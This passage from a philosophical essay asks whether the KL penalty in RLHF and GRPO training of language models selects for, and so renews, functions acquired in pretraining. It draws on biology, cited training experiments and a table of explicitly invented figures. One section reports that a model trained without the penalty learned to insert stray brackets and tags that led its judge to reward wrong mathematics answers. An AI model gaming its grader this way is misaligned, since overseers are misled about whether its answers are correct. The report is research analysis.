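However, training code does not always do what the textbook objective implies. Many developers who use GRPO put the DeepSeekMath estimate of the divergence directly into the loss. *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) shows that the updates then follow, on average, the gradient of KL(q ‖ p), at least when the answers come from the current policy. The plain logarithm has an average gradient of zero when it is put in the loss, so it doesn't pull the policy in any direction, according to *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (2025). In that paper's experiments, the policy drifted without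 restraint. *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (2025) reports that several open-source programs estimate the penalty in the loss and that this usually gives the wrong gradient. Putting the plain logarithm into the reward, as OpenAI did, avoids the problem. The DeepSeekMath estimate gives biased gradients even in the reward, according to *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025).

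The form of the equation doesn't prove that the penalty in much of GRPO training is migration and so can't renew anything. Any smooth change in a set of positive probabilities fits the replicator equation if we define fitness as each type's rate of growth; here, that fitness is q_i/p_i. The island is a case of migration because animals arrive from somewhere else. In GRPO, no answers arrive from the reference model. The policy writes them all, and the training program weights each by q_i/p_i − 1. If D's probability had fallen to 0.0001, the policy would hardly ever write it, but when it did, the weight would be 999. Disproportionate pushes of this kind made DeepSeek's training unstable. So the process still scores variants that the policy produced, even though the average result looks like migration.

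Pretraining fits the island case better, because it has the same average push but its tokens come from human writers. This is a problem for anyone who thinks that pretraining gives functions by selection, though less so for those who, like Shea, think that learning from feedback is enough.

### Stabilising selection, faithful copying or constraint?

Stabilising selection keeps a population near its present state by removing departures from it. For example, birds that lay too many or too few eggs raise fewer chicks. The penalty does something similar, but it stabilises a mixture of answers rather than favouring a single one, so the Hawk–Dove balance is a closer comparison than the birds' eggs. Griffiths would add that even on prompts where the policy never left the reference, selection would have acted if variants had appeared.

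One could object that the penalty is more like accurate copying than selection. Cells check their DNA for errors when they copy it, which preserves useful and useless sequences alike. Similarly, in evolutionary models of language learning, a mutation rate of zero means that learners always learn their teachers' grammar (*On equilibrium properties of the replicator-mutator equation in deterministic and random games*, 2019). The reference model could correspond to the teacher, and the model being trained to the learner.

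The KL penalty differs from perfect copying because it restores an earlier state instead of preserving the latest one. If each generation copies its parents perfectly, a population that has drifted to 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 will stay there. If a policy has drifted to those values, the penalty takes it back to 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1.

Copying better describes a different penalty, which compares the policy with its immediately preceding version. Rad and colleagues show that maximizing the reward under that penalty gives each answer a new probability proportional to its old probability times an exponential of its advantage (how much better it scored than the average). The new policy inherits the old probability, which the exponential then adjusts by selection. A penalty towards a frozen model doesn't play this part in inheritance, because it changes the scores.

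A stronger version of the copying view compares the penalty to a scribe who keeps going back to the oldest manuscript, which would undo drift. This comparison also captures the fact that the penalty restores the reference probabilities regardless of what the answers contain. But a scribe simply corrects a departure, whereas the penalty weighs it against the reward. With β = 1, for example, C rises from 0.3 to 0.54 and stays there. The penalty can also restore M only by making M score better than its rivals when the policy writes it. Training therefore enforces the standard by selection, though the scribe comparison does explain where the standard comes from.

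The last possibility is that the penalty is a constraint, which limits the variants that selection can choose from. For example, a pig can't grow wings, however useful they would be. Okasha includes the absence of genetic constraints among the conditions for selection to produce well-adapted organisms. The penalty certainly rules out any answer that the reference model never gives. Ziegler and colleagues also sometimes adjusted β to keep the divergence near a target, in which case β served to enforce a limit. But for all other answers, a high enough reward can outweigh the penalty, so the policy can give almost any answer.

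Stabilising selection on the mixture of answers is therefore the best of the three descriptions of the textbook penalty, if competing answers count as a population.

### Can selection that depends on frequency give functions?

A difficulty specific to this kind of selection is that the penalty's effect on M's fitness changes with M's frequency, even though M is the same answer throughout. With β = 1, the penalty adds 0.41 to M's fitness when M's probability is 0.4, adds nothing when it is 0.6, and subtracts 0.41 when it is 0.9.

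Christie, Brusse and colleagues argue in *Are biological traits explained by their 'selected effect' functions?* that the selected-effects theory fails in such cases. Griffiths, whose definition allowed for Hawks and Doves, is a co-author. The theory's great strength is supposed to be that a trait's function explains why the trait exists. Christie and colleagues think this is true only if the trait's advantage over its rivals stays roughly constant during selection.

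Their main example is the Gouldian finch of northern Australia. Red-headed finches are aggressive and drive black-headed ones out of nesting holes. Black-headed finches fight less and put more effort into raising their young. As with Hawks and Doves, the two types do equally well at a certain balance, here about one red head to three black. The selected-effects theory says that the function of the red heads' raised hormone levels is to defeat rivals for nests. Christie and colleagues accept that the theory implies this, but defeating rivals doesn't explain why a quarter of the finches are red-headed, or why there are two types. It may not even explain why red heads exist, because in a published model of the species, a population of only red heads collapses.

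They make the same point about zebras. Suppose that biting flies evolve to prefer whichever coat is most common. Stripes would then deter flies only while stripes were rare, and "stripes are for deterring flies" would leave out the most important part of the explanation. The KL penalty acts rather like these flies, since it penalizes any answer that becomes too common relative to the reference model.

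Okasha replies that Christie and colleagues expect functions to explain too much. Even in simple cases, a trait's function is only part of the explanation of why the trait exists, along with the ancestral population, the available alternatives and the genetics. The full history need only determine the function, and nobody should expect to work out the history from the function alone.

Christie and colleagues also describe a population of red heads that black heads invade. The red heads decline to a quarter of the population and are never the fitter type during the decline, so they seem to have no function. Okasha answers, much as Griffiths did about Doves, that a trait can have a function because selection maintains it. Red heads persist because they win nests, and selection would soon eliminate them if they stopped. M also declines in RLHF before it levels off, so the penalty can give it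 a function only if the same answer applies.

Okasha thinks the theory works when selection leads to a stable balance in which each individual does as well as it can, given what the others are doing. It has serious trouble when there is no such balance. Male side-blotched lizards in California come in three types, each of which beats one of the others and loses to the third, as in rock-paper-scissors, so their numbers rise and fall in cycles. At any time, most of the lizards follow a strategy that selection is working against. The theory implies that their strategies have functions, but Okasha doesn't think they do. If the theory also required a trait to be useful now, the strategies would gain and lose their functions over each cycle.

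With a fixed reward and a fixed reference model, the penalized objective has a single optimum, and under the replicator equation every policy that gives all the answers some probability moves towards it. At the optimum, all the answers are equally fit. *From Poincaré Recurrence to Convergence in Imperfect Information Games* (2020) shows that comparable adjustments to the rewards can make learning settle even in games where it would otherwise cycle, though at a slightly different equilibrium. Resetting the reference or retraining the reward model moves the optimum, but doesn't by itself create a cycle.

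The comparison with the finches is weaker in another respect. Their balance depends on what the two types do, so the proportions would change if red heads stopped winning nests. The penalty's balance comes from the reference model's stored probabilities. With equal rewards, the penalty would return M to 0.6 even if M no longer fooled anyone, or if medical research showed that M was true after all. Okasha can say that winning nests is an indispensable part of why there are red-headed finches. The corresponding explanation for M is only how often the reference model gave that answer, which leaves open whether anything M does plays a part.

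## If it selects, what does it select for?

On modern-history theories, the penalty can maintain a function only if it favours an answer because of something the answer does. Philosophers of biology distinguish "selection of" a thing, for whatever reason, from "selection for" what it does.

### A toy that sorts balls

The philosopher Elliott Sober introduced the distinction between "selection of" and "selection for" in 1984 with the example of a child's toy. Artiga (2011), in *On Several Misuses of Sober's Selection for/Selection of Distinction*, describes the toy as a cylinder with three levels. Layers with holes separate the levels, and the upper layer has larger holes than the lower one. A child puts in small red balls, medium blue balls and large yellow balls, then shakes the toy, and the red balls end up at the bottom. In Sober's terms, there was selection of red balls and of small balls,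 since they are the same balls. But there was selection only for smallness, because the balls fell to the bottom due to their size.

Sober (2008), in *Fodor's Bubbe Meise Against Darwinism*, distinguishes selection of a trait from selection for it. There is selection of a trait if individuals with it are fitter on average than individuals without it, whether or not the trait causes the difference. There is selection for a trait if having it causes organisms to survive and reproduce better.

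Sober was replying to the philosopher Jerry Fodor, who argued that when two traits always occur together, only the intentions of a Mother Nature or laws about which traits are fitter could settle which one was selected for. Fodor held that neither exists. But he accepted that the toy selects for shape or size and not for colour, because of how it is built. Sober asks why mechanisms in nature can't settle the matter in the same way. The KL penalty leaves even less room for doubt, because anyone can check in the training code which quantities the penalty uses.

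Selection for a trait can continue after selection of it has stopped. Jeler's *Trait-centered vs. fitness-centered definitions of natural selection* discusses another of Sober's examples, in which one type of animal resists predators better and another resists disease better. If these advantages balance exactly, neither type is fitter overall, although both kinds of resistance still save lives. A similar balance appeared in a laboratory study of water boatmen, which are aquatic insects. Competition between males favoured large bodies and small claws on the front legs, but large males also tended to have large claws, so claw size made no overall difference to mating success.

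M is in a similar position when training reaches the optimum, where the reward pushes its probability down exactly as fast as the penalty pushes it up. *The natures of selection* points out that Sober sometimes equates selection with differences in fitness and sometimes with selection for properties. At the optimum all the answers are equally fit, so the penalty has stopped selecting on the first reading but not on the second. The water boatmen case supports the second reading, since it would be odd to deny that selection was acting on their claws. But if the penalty is still selecting at the optimum, one has to say which property of M it favours.

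### Swapping the reference model

M is what people commonly write about knuckles, and the reference model assigns it a high probability. These two properties usually go together. Pretraining favoured M because of the first. To find out which one the penalty favours, we have to separate them, as dropping a small green ball into the toy could separate size from colour.

Suppose someone edits the pretraining text so that six passages in ten claim that cracking your knuckles turns your fingers blue, which nobody has ever believed. A model trained on this text gives the claim a probability of 0.6, and developers use that model as the reference. If all answers earn the same reward, β is 1, and the policy gives the claim a probability of 0.4, the penalty adds 0.41 to the claim's fitness, the same amount it added to M under the original reference. People still write M, but it has almost no probability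 under the new reference, so the penalty pushes the policy away from it.

The penalty favours likeness to the reference, whatever produced the reference. If someone assigned the reference's probabilities by rolling dice, the penalty would hold the policy to them just as firmly. The swap alone doesn't show this, because the corrupted model also learned by predicting text. A defender could say that its claim about blue fingers has the function of matching the text it learned from, and that the penalty preserves this function too. Probabilities assigned by dice have no such function, because they weren't learned from any text.

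This argument may prove too much, because selection always depends on the environment. Sober criticises Fodor for asking whether it is better in general to be big or small, when the answer depends on the species' predators, climate and other traits. Similarly, a zebra's stripes can be for deterring biting flies where there are some, even though they would not benefit a zebra in a country without them. Perhaps swapping the reference is also just a change of environment.

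The comparison fails if we keep the environment fixed and change what the trait does. Striped zebras would lose their advantage if stripes stopped deterring flies, but the penalty would go on protecting M even if people stopped writing it, because the frozen reference would still give it a probability of 0.6.

Goode and Griffiths, whose 1995 paper Artiga examines, raise a more technical worry. They warn that imagining two properties apart shows which one was selected for only if the properties compete. A machine that lets through only red balls selects for redness and also for colour, because being red is a way of being coloured. Similarly, they say, a polar bear's coat may be selected both for being warm and for enhancing fitness. If we treated these as competing, we would conclude that selection favoured the coat for enhancing fitness and not for being warm, which is absurd. "Likeness to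 the reference", like "enhancing fitness", may only restate that an answer is favoured, in which case matching human writing could be how M comes to be favoured by the penalty.

Artiga replies that two properties are on different levels only if one guarantees the other. Anything red must be coloured, but a coat can be warm without enhancing fitness. By this standard, matching human writing and resembling the reference model do compete, since an answer can do either without the other. But Artiga's reply doesn't avoid the absurd conclusion about the coat, so it seems safer to rely on causes and use the imagined cases only to help find them. During RLHF, the training program reads the reference model's probabilities, and it reads what people wrote only if developers mix pretraining text into the run.

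What people wrote is still one of the causes, because it determined those probabilities. But the toy can have a cause like that too. If all the small balls came from a factory in Leeds, their origin would explain why they are small, and their size would explain why they fell, but the toy would not be selecting for coming from Leeds.

### Same answers, different workings

The penalty also depends only on the probabilities of answers, not on how the model arrives at them. Sober's toy has the same limitation, since a hollow ball falls through the holes as easily as a solid one of the same size.

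Suppose the reference model gives M with probability 0.6 because an internal feature tracks what people commonly believe about joints. Further training could replace that feature with a memorised rule for questions about knuckles. If every answer kept the same probability, the penalty would be zero before and after the replacement. Someone who thinks functions belong to internal features therefore couldn't conclude from the unchanged probabilities that the feature still exists, let alone that it has kept its function.

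The penalty can still preserve a feature. It acts on features through their effects on the policy's answers, much as natural selection acts on genes through their effects on the animal, even though different genes can sometimes produce the same trait. If removing a feature would change the answers, and nothing else in the model could make up for the loss, the penalty favors keeping it. But the feature's recent contribution would then be to keep the answers close to the reference model's. It would persist because it helps reproduce that model's probabilities, whether or not it still tracks anybody's beliefs.

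### Does likeness carry the earlier selection with it?

A defender of the penalty could accept all this and still say that likeness to the reference model is enough. Copying a gene doesn't depend on what the gene does either. Genes keep their functions because copying passes on the results of earlier selection, and the penalty might pass on the results of pretraining in the same way. M would then persist because pretraining favoured it for matching human writing and the penalty preserved it by keeping the model close to the reference model.

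That is a good account of how M's history reaches the present, but a less convincing one of recent selection. In DNA repair, a cell uses the undamaged strand of a DNA molecule as a template for correcting the damaged one. The template resembles a reference model, and repair resembles the penalty in restoring an earlier sequence. But cells also repair stretches of DNA that do nothing for the organism, and repair doesn't give those stretches functions. A working gene has its function because animals with a broken copy do worse.

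Repair could still affect how long a function lasts. Griffiths counts selection as recent if it occurred within the time a useless trait would take to degenerate, and better repair slows degeneration. A well-repaired gene might therefore keep a function it acquired through selection in the very distant past. Repair would then prolong the function without renewing it.

Another defense of the penalty, based on the clause about missing mutations in Griffiths's definition, works only for runs that mix in pretraining text. The clause lets a trait keep its function if selection would have acted but too few variants appeared. Hearts keep their function through a period without mutations because worse hearts would have killed the animals that had them. For M, the question is what would have happened if, without the penalty, the policy had stopped matching human writing. Next-token training would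 have corrected it, but in runs without pretraining text that training was over. The reward would have corrected it only if the reward model scored the more common answer higher.

The KL penalty does not protect important answers more than unimportant ones. If an answer becomes twice as likely as it is under the reference model, its score falls by the same amount whether the answer concerns a drug dose or a greeting. The penalty therefore differs from canalisation, although canalisation looks like a more promising comparison. In canalisation, selection makes an important trait resistant to mutations, so the trait's usefulness helps to explain its protection.

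Resetting the reference further weakens the copying argument as a defence of pretraining functions. After each reset, the penalty protects whatever the previous round left, and in the knuckle example five rounds bring M down to 0.01. Staying close to the latest reference then mostly preserves what the reward favoured. Some of pretraining's influence survives in the odds between M and D, which the resets don't change. But by the defender's own argument, the functions the penalty now transmits would come mainly from RLHF.

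Frequent resets also make the penalty look more like ordinary inheritance. This fits the comparison with genes better, but it means that only the reward selects between one generation and the next.

### The engineers' reasons

Developers include the penalty to keep the model fluent and preserve its knowledge, not because they value likeness to the reference model for its own sake. They would probably drop the penalty if it preserved nothing they cared about. Perhaps their reasons for including it determine what it selects for.

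Griffiths's extension of his theory to artefacts supports this. People choose among designs, by trying them out or only imagining them, and copy the ones that meet their needs. If toolmakers try various shapes over many generations and copy the best-balanced one most often, that shape has the function of balancing the tool, even if nobody ever realises why it works. In the same way, a team that compares training recipes and keeps the one whose models write fluently is selecting for fluency.

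But this selection gives a function first of all to the penalty, which is for keeping the model fluent. It doesn't follow that whatever the penalty keeps also has a function. The preservatives in a stuffed bird are there to keep its wings intact, but the wings are no longer for flying.

Developers also choose among finished models. If they release the model that writes most fluently and discard the others, the dispositions behind its fluency help to explain why that model is in use. This kind of selection is closer to what a modern-history theorist needs, but it acts on whole models and covers only what developers test for or would notice. For example, OpenAI's researchers changed their training method after noticing that reinforcement learning had lowered scores on public benchmarks. Developers don't keep a model because it repeats a myth about knuckles, so if M survives in the chosen model,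 there has been selection of M without selection for it, as with heavy coats in polar bears. C could be selected for if developers test for accuracy.

The functions would also be the same if developers had preserved fluency in another way, such as gradient regularization. The developers would be selecting the functions through their choices, with the penalty as one of their tools.

Another problem with relying on designers' intentions is that it switches from biological functions to the functions of artefacts. Griffiths gives the example of old racing cars with tapered tails, which designers added because of a false theory about drag. The tails never made a car more streamlined, but streamlining was their function, because the designers selected them for that in an imagined world where the theory was true. Likewise, if developers wrongly believed that the penalty preserved knowledge, preserving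 knowledge would still be its function. Natural selection, however, can favour a trait only for something it actually does, so Griffiths says that he can't offer a single theory of proper functions for both artefacts and biological traits.

*Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* (2026) argues that an AI system has a "deployment function" to do something if people design, deploy or use it to do that thing. On this view, a chatbot that a company deploys to answer factual questions has the function of answering them, even if its training rewarded only next-token prediction. A part of the system has a function if it contributes to what the system is for.

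Engineers usually don't know what the parts of a neural network do, and the philosopher Clint Hurshman has argued that these parts therefore can't get functions from anybody's intentions. The proposal's counterexample is Roman concrete, which is unusually durable in seawater because certain minerals in it form plates that resist fracture. The Romans didn't know about the plates, but they wanted concrete that lasted in the sea, and the minerals contribute to that by forming the plates. Forming plates can therefore be the minerals' function even though nobody knew about it.

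On this view, a feature that helps a medical chatbot give C has a function, while one that makes it give M doesn't contribute to what the chatbot is for. If another company used the same model to write realistic forum posts, giving M about as often as people do might be what it was for. Training history makes no difference in either case. The stated advantage of ignoring it is that researchers who study the insides of models usually want to know how the parts affect present performance. But a view that ignores training history can't show that the KL penalty renews anything. A deployment function doesn't need renewal by training, and it ends when people stop using the system for that purpose.

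### A penalty that depends on success

The swapped-reference test works because the ordinary penalty protects right and wrong answers alike. Developers could change that. *Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (August 2026) says that a penalty on the full range of answers can preserve "ineffective or erroneous modes" as well as useful behaviour. It proposes correctness-conditioned KL (CoKL), which compares the policy with the reference model only on correct answers.

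For example, if C consists of two wordings, to which the reference model gives probabilities of 0.2 and 0.1, the model is correct 30% of the time. It is twice as likely to give one correct wording as the other, and six times as likely to give M as D. An ordinary KL penalty discourages changes to all three figures, while CoKL discourages changes only to the ratio between the two correct wordings.

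This changes the optimum substantially. If correct answers earn a reward of 1 and β is 1, the optimal policy under the ordinary penalty is correct only 54% of the time, with M at 40%. Reversing the divergence raises the share of correct answers only to 55%. Under CoKL, the optimal policy is always correct, using one wording two thirds of the time and the other one third. M disappears, and so does D, because admitting ignorance earns no reward from a checker that only sorts answers into correct and incorrect.

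Before training begins, the reference model answers a set of prompts, and a checking program discards the wrong answers. During training, each CoKL update raises the probability of the stored correct answers and lowers the probability of correct answers that the policy has just written. These two effects cancel when the policy assigns the same relative probabilities to correct answers as the reference model does. If none of the policy's new answers to a prompt is correct, the update only raises the probability of the stored answers.

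The researchers tested CoKL by training three small Qwen3 models on mathematics and then on chat, to see how much mathematics they forgot. In the table's mathematics results, 0 is the model's score after chat training without a penalty, and 100 is its score just after mathematics training. In the chat results, 0 is its score before chat training, and 100 is its score after chat training without a penalty.

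| Penalty during chat training | 0.6 billion parameters: maths / chat | 1.7 billion: maths / chat | 4 billion: maths / chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, textbook direction | 68 / 85 | 26 / 102 | −340 / 78 |
| Ordinary, reversed direction | 71 / 93 | 73 / 98 | 45 / 102 |
| CoKL | 72 / 101 | 75 / 101 | 46 / 104 |

CoKL had the best combined score at every size. But CoKL also uses the reversed direction, and that seems to account for most of its advantage over the textbook penalty in mathematics. Compared with the ordinary reversed penalty, it retained only slightly more mathematics and did somewhat better at chat. (The −340 means that the largest model forgot more with the textbook penalty than with none. The scale can exaggerate such a result if the two scores that define it are close together.)

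The reference was the model after mathematics training, so CoKL protected the results of the most recent stage rather than a pretraining skill in any simple sense. The same thing happens after a reference reset.

With the corrupted reference, CoKL's checker would reject the claim about blue fingers, so the penalty wouldn't protect it. An answer now has to be correct to get any protection, so its success is part of the reason it persists. Likeness to the reference still matters, because if the corrupted model had an odd preference for one correct wording, CoKL would preserve it. In its exact form, CoKL only maintains the proportions among correct answers. The reward favours them over wrong ones, although the missing downward push also favours correct answers when the policy has written none.

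CoKL shows that a developer can make the penalty depend on success. But CoKL defines success as correctness, while pretraining favoured M because it matched what people write, so CoKL can't renew M's old function. To do that, a penalty would have to check answers against human writing, and mixing pretraining text into RLHF already does this directly.

### M and C under each theory

To apply the theories, suppose for the sake of argument that competing answers count as a population and that pretraining gave the dispositions behind both M and C the function of matching what people write. Suppose also that RLHF uses the usual KL penalty with a fixed reference model, and that the reward favours C because C is correct.

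Garson's generalised theory needs the fewest of these assumptions. Bourrat (2021) describes it as covering cases where selection is a simple sorting process. The penalty therefore counts as selection more easily under this theory, but the theory doesn't change what the penalty selects for.

| Theory | Is M still for matching what people write? | What is C for? |
|---|---|---|
| Godfrey-Smith | No, because nothing has recently favoured it for that | Being correct |
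| Griffiths | Only if pretraining still counts as recent | Being correct, and matching what people write if pretraining still counts as recent |
| Garson, generalised theory | No; at most, it is for matching the reference model | Being correct |
| Schwartz | No, because matching people no longer helps M to persist | Being correct |
| Buller, weak theory | Yes, because past usefulness has no time limit | Both |
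| Brunet and colleagues, strong concept | No; M is a relic | Neither, on a strict reading |
| Brunet and colleagues, weak concept | No | Being correct |
| Deployment functions | Only if people use the model to imitate human writing | Being correct, if people use the model to answer questions |

C has no function on the strong concept because its origin and its maintenance involve different effects. Pretraining produced the disposition to give C because some people write C, whereas RLHF kept and strengthened it because C is correct. Someone could avoid this result by treating the rise from 0.3 to 0.54 as the origin of a new trait, but the theory doesn't specify how large a change must be to count as a new trait.

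M can keep its old function on two of the historical theories, but the penalty doesn't renew it on either. Buller's weak theory doesn't require renewal. On Griffiths's theory, M keeps the function unless RLHF has lasted long enough for a useless disposition to decay, and the penalty can only lengthen the time that decay takes.

Fluency, the engineers' favourite example, fits Schwartz's account better than M does. Pretraining favoured grammatical sentences because people write them, and they still help an answer earn a high reward because people write and read that way. Fluency therefore meets both of his conditions if earning reward counts as contributing to survival. The penalty may then be part of the reason the model still writes grammatically, but it only has to preserve that disposition while the disposition remains useful, not select for grammar.

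## Would pretrained behaviour lapse without the penalty?

On Griffiths's theory, M keeps its pretraining function until RLHF has lasted long enough for a useless disposition to decay. Griffiths defined this period for animals using mutation rates and population size. For a language model, we can measure it more directly by setting β to zero and counting the updates until a behaviour that earns no reward has mostly disappeared.

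### A clock that counts updates

Suppose that without a penalty, M for such a behaviour halves every 500 updates. It would fall from 0.6 to 0.3 after 500 updates, 0.15 after 1,000 and about 0.04 after 2,000. Griffiths requires a "significant" amount of decay but gives no figure. If we take that to mean a fall to a tenth of the starting value, the period is about 1,660 updates.

After a run of 1,000 updates, pretraining would then still count as recent, and M's function would still be to match what people write. After 10,000 updates, pretraining would no longer count as recent, and M would be a vestige unless something else had renewed its function. Both lengths are realistic, since Ackermann and colleagues trained some of their models for 1,000 updates and DeepSeek-R1-Zero was trained for 10,400 steps.

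The period would also differ between training runs of the same length, since larger updates can change a model faster. Griffiths points out that on his definition a trait can be a vestige in one population but not in another. A disposition could likewise be a vestige in one training run but not in another.

A steady halving is a simplification. If C earns a reward of 1 and M earns nothing, M's proportional rate of decline under the replicator equation equals C's probability. That rate would more than triple as C's probability rose from 0.3 to nearly 1.

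Behaviours would also lapse over different periods. Griffiths attributes the shrinking of useless organs to the disadvantage of producing them. Producing M has a similar disadvantage, because each time the model answers M, it could have answered C. A turn of phrase that doesn't affect the reward has no such disadvantage, so its probability would drift randomly and it might last far longer.

We should measure the decay with the penalty off, even though β is not zero in most RLHF. If the reward doesn't distinguish between the answers, a penalty towards a fixed reference keeps returning M to 0.6. M would then never decay, and pretraining would count as recent however long RLHF went on.

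Whether that is a fair way to measure the period depends on what the penalty is. If it is a form of selection, we have to switch it off to see how long a useless disposition would last. But we have a reason to leave it on if it is more like DNA repair, which lowers the mutation rate.

### Three results of a paired run

One could test whether the penalty maintains M by training two copies of a model on the same prompts with the same rewards, using the penalty for only one. The figures below are invented.

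| M after 2,000 updates without the penalty | M after 2,000 updates with it | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.58 | 0.59 | M persists through inertia |
| 0.04 | 0.55 | The penalty maintains M |
| 0.04 | 0.05 | The penalty fails to maintain M |

The first result is evidence of inertia only if the reward doesn't favour M. *Echo Chamber* (2025), whose experiments varied the KL coefficient between 0 and 0.01, mainly claims that reinforcement learning can strengthen what a model already does. So if a pretrained behaviour lasts without the penalty, the reward may be maintaining it.

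Inertia can also come from a lack of variation. If the policy gives M 99% of the time and training uses eight answers per question, all eight will be M in about 92% of sets. Those sets contain no other answer to reward, so even a false answer that would earn less reward than C may last a long time. Lack of variation is one of the kinds of non-selective maintenance that Schwartz described.

On Griffiths's theory, the second result is worse than the first for somebody who thinks that the penalty renews pretraining functions, though it might seem the best one. If M decays within 2,000 updates when the penalty is off, pretraining is no longer recent by then. To keep its function, M would need newer selection for matching what people write, but the penalty favours M only for resembling the reference model. If M hardly decays without the penalty, the period that counts as recent is longer than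 2,000 updates, and M keeps its old function with no help from the penalty.

For Godfrey-Smith, M has no function in either case. Inertia isn't selection, and the penalty's selection is for the wrong effect.

### Abilities that last without a penalty

Researchers have mostly measured whether a model keeps its scores on standard tests, which is not quite the same as whether it still follows a habit like M. Their results with language models are closest to the first row of the table.

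Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, trained Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct separately on mathematics, chemistry questions and the use of software tools. They compared supervised fine-tuning with GRPO, which they ran without a KL penalty and with a reward only for success. They tested the models on six unrelated benchmarks, including TruthfulQA and tests of programming and common sense.

With reinforcement learning and no penalty, the models improved at the new task while their scores on the old benchmarks hardly changed. Supervised fine-tuning reached similar scores on the new task but damaged the old abilities, most severely after training on mathematics. There was no matching run with a penalty, but the results are enough to show that something other than the penalty can preserve these abilities.

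Lai, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Naturally Mitigates Forgetting in Continual Post-Training*, reached a similar conclusion with a model that handles images as well as text. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct on seven tasks in sequence. After supervised fine-tuning, accuracy on one of them, ScienceQA, had dropped from 95.2% to 76.1%, and the score on MMMU, a general test, had dropped from 52.1% to 40.1%. With reinforcement learning, the MMMU score rose slightly, to 54.2%. Their standard reinforcement learning runs used a KL penalty (β = 0.01), but after further experiments they concluded that the penalty was not the main reason for the stability.

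Shenfeld and colleagues think the main reason is that reinforcement learning trains a model on its own answers. They compared four training methods on the chemistry task. The two that used the model's own answers preserved its old abilities better than the two that used answers from elsewhere. Also training the model away from wrong answers made little difference.

They also prove a result about rewards that depend only on whether an answer is correct. Under idealised conditions, training without a penalty ends at the always-correct policy with the smallest KL divergence from the starting model. If C has two wordings, with probabilities of 0.2 and 0.1 under the starting model, this policy uses the first wording 2/3 of the time and the second 1/3 of the time, with a divergence of 1.20. Supervised fine-tuning on examples that use only the rarer wording would produce a divergence of 2.30.

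Real algorithms don't necessarily behave this way. In Rad and colleagues' analysis of GRPO, the more common of two equally good answers gradually displaces the other. But the theorem suggests why training can preserve much of the pretrained behaviour even when the objective doesn't refer to the starting model. Under the theorem, training keeps the proportions among correct answers, which CoKL is designed to protect.

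None of this preserves M, because the always-correct policy never gives M on a question about knuckles, however close it is to the starting model in other respects. So the evidence for inertia is much stronger for abilities that the reward does not directly affect than for answers that compete with rewarded ones.

Lai and colleagues explain the stability differently. They argue that reinforcement learning concentrates its updates on questions the model can already answer to some extent. If all eight answers to a difficult question earn the same low reward, GRPO gives each an advantage of zero, so the reward produces no update. Supervised fine-tuning would still train the model towards the dataset's answer. The two explanations are compatible, because a model has to produce some successful answers before it can learn from them.

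### Weights that don't change

The model's weights may be another source of inertia. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared published models before and after reinforcement learning and similar preference training. Between 68.5% and 96% of the weights were unchanged, to within a very small tolerance. The figure was 86% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which had an unusually long training run. Supervised fine-tuning left only 6–15% of the weights unchanged.

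Another experiment trained Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct using a version of GRPO, with and without the KL penalty. With the penalty, 69.8% of the weights stayed the same, compared with 68.8% without it. The penalty therefore seems to have almost no effect on how many weights change.

Shenfeld and colleagues found that the sparse updates in their own experiments, which resemble a low mutation rate in biology, came from rounding. They had stored the weights in bfloat16, a compact number format that can't represent small differences. Near 0.02, for instance, neighbouring values are about 0.0001 apart, so a much smaller update rounds to no change. When they repeated the training in a more precise format, the models performed identically and the updates were no longer sparse.

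Rounding can make a weight persist without selection. When the training program calculates a change small enough to be rounded away, the weight stays the same whether or not it does anything useful.

A model's dispositions could also change even if most of its weights didn't. Mukherjee and colleagues found that the changed weights were spread across nearly all of the network. Changing a fifth of the weights could be enough to make a model answer C instead of M. In a small test network, Shenfeld and colleagues found that the overall size of the weight changes accounted for only 34% to 58% of the variation in how much the network forgot, depending on the measure, whereas KL divergence accounted for 96%.

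### When removing the penalty does harm

The clearest loss in a language model is the collapse of Ackermann and colleagues' 1.5-billion-parameter model. Without the penalty, it learned to add stray brackets and tags that led the judge to reward wrong mathematics answers. This fits the second row of the table and resembles a trait becoming useless, because the model no longer needed correct answers to earn reward.

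But the reference model was right only 37.5% of the time, and the model trained with the penalty (β = 0.05) reached 55.5%, so the penalty can't have kept the model accurate just by holding it close to the reference. A better explanation is that the penalty kept the model away from wrong answers that the judge scored highly, so the judge's scores continued to favour correct ones. If so, the reward maintained the model's ability to answer correctly, under conditions that the penalty preserved.

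The effect was weaker in a 0.5-billion-parameter model, which started at 3% and reached 20.7% without the penalty and 24.2% with it. These figures are averages over three runs, while the larger model's collapse appears to come from a single run.

A rule-based reward made unpenalised training much safer. Ackermann and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on harder mathematics problems for 1,000 updates without a penalty. Its accuracy on the hardest group of questions rose from 11.7% to 15.2% in the first 250 updates, then fell to 14.3%. The model finished above its starting accuracy in every difficulty group.

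Ackermann and colleagues' RLHF results are harder to use for this purpose. Without a penalty, the 0.5-billion-parameter model won 12.8% of comparisons, the same as before reinforcement learning, and the 1.5-billion-parameter model improved only from 20.6% to 21.7%. With the penalty, the models won 16.9% and 27.6% respectively. But they stopped training early, based on the win rate, so these figures don't show how far the models would have declined if training had continued. A test of whether behaviour lapses would have to continue training even when a run was going badly.

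Outside language, removing the penalty sometimes causes an agent to lose a skill completely. *XQCfD* (2026) describes reinforcement learning on 11 control tasks, starting from policies that had learned to imitate demonstrations. In six of them, the agent completely unlearned its initial behaviour without KL regularisation and never recovered it. In the other five, the initial policy was weak, so the agent had little skill to lose.

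Here too the penalty maintains the skills, but the result doesn't measure Griffiths's period, because the agents lost skills that would still have earned them reward. That loss is more like an injury than the decay of a useless organ. *XQCfD* doesn't establish why more experience failed to restore the skills.

### When the penalty fails

*Towards Continual Learning* (2026) reports a case similar to the third row. Its experiments used supervised fine-tuning to train Qwen3-8B to answer financial and scientific questions, with an added KL penalty towards a frozen copy of the original model. The penalty's coefficient was 0.001, 0.01 or 0.1, and the financial experiments also included a run without the penalty.

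The original model averaged 78.0% across five tests of other abilities, including programming, school mathematics and following instructions. With a weak penalty, the model forgot about as much as it did without one. A stronger penalty could make the model learn less of the new task without restoring the old abilities. Restricting the directions in which training could move the weights reduced forgetting more consistently.

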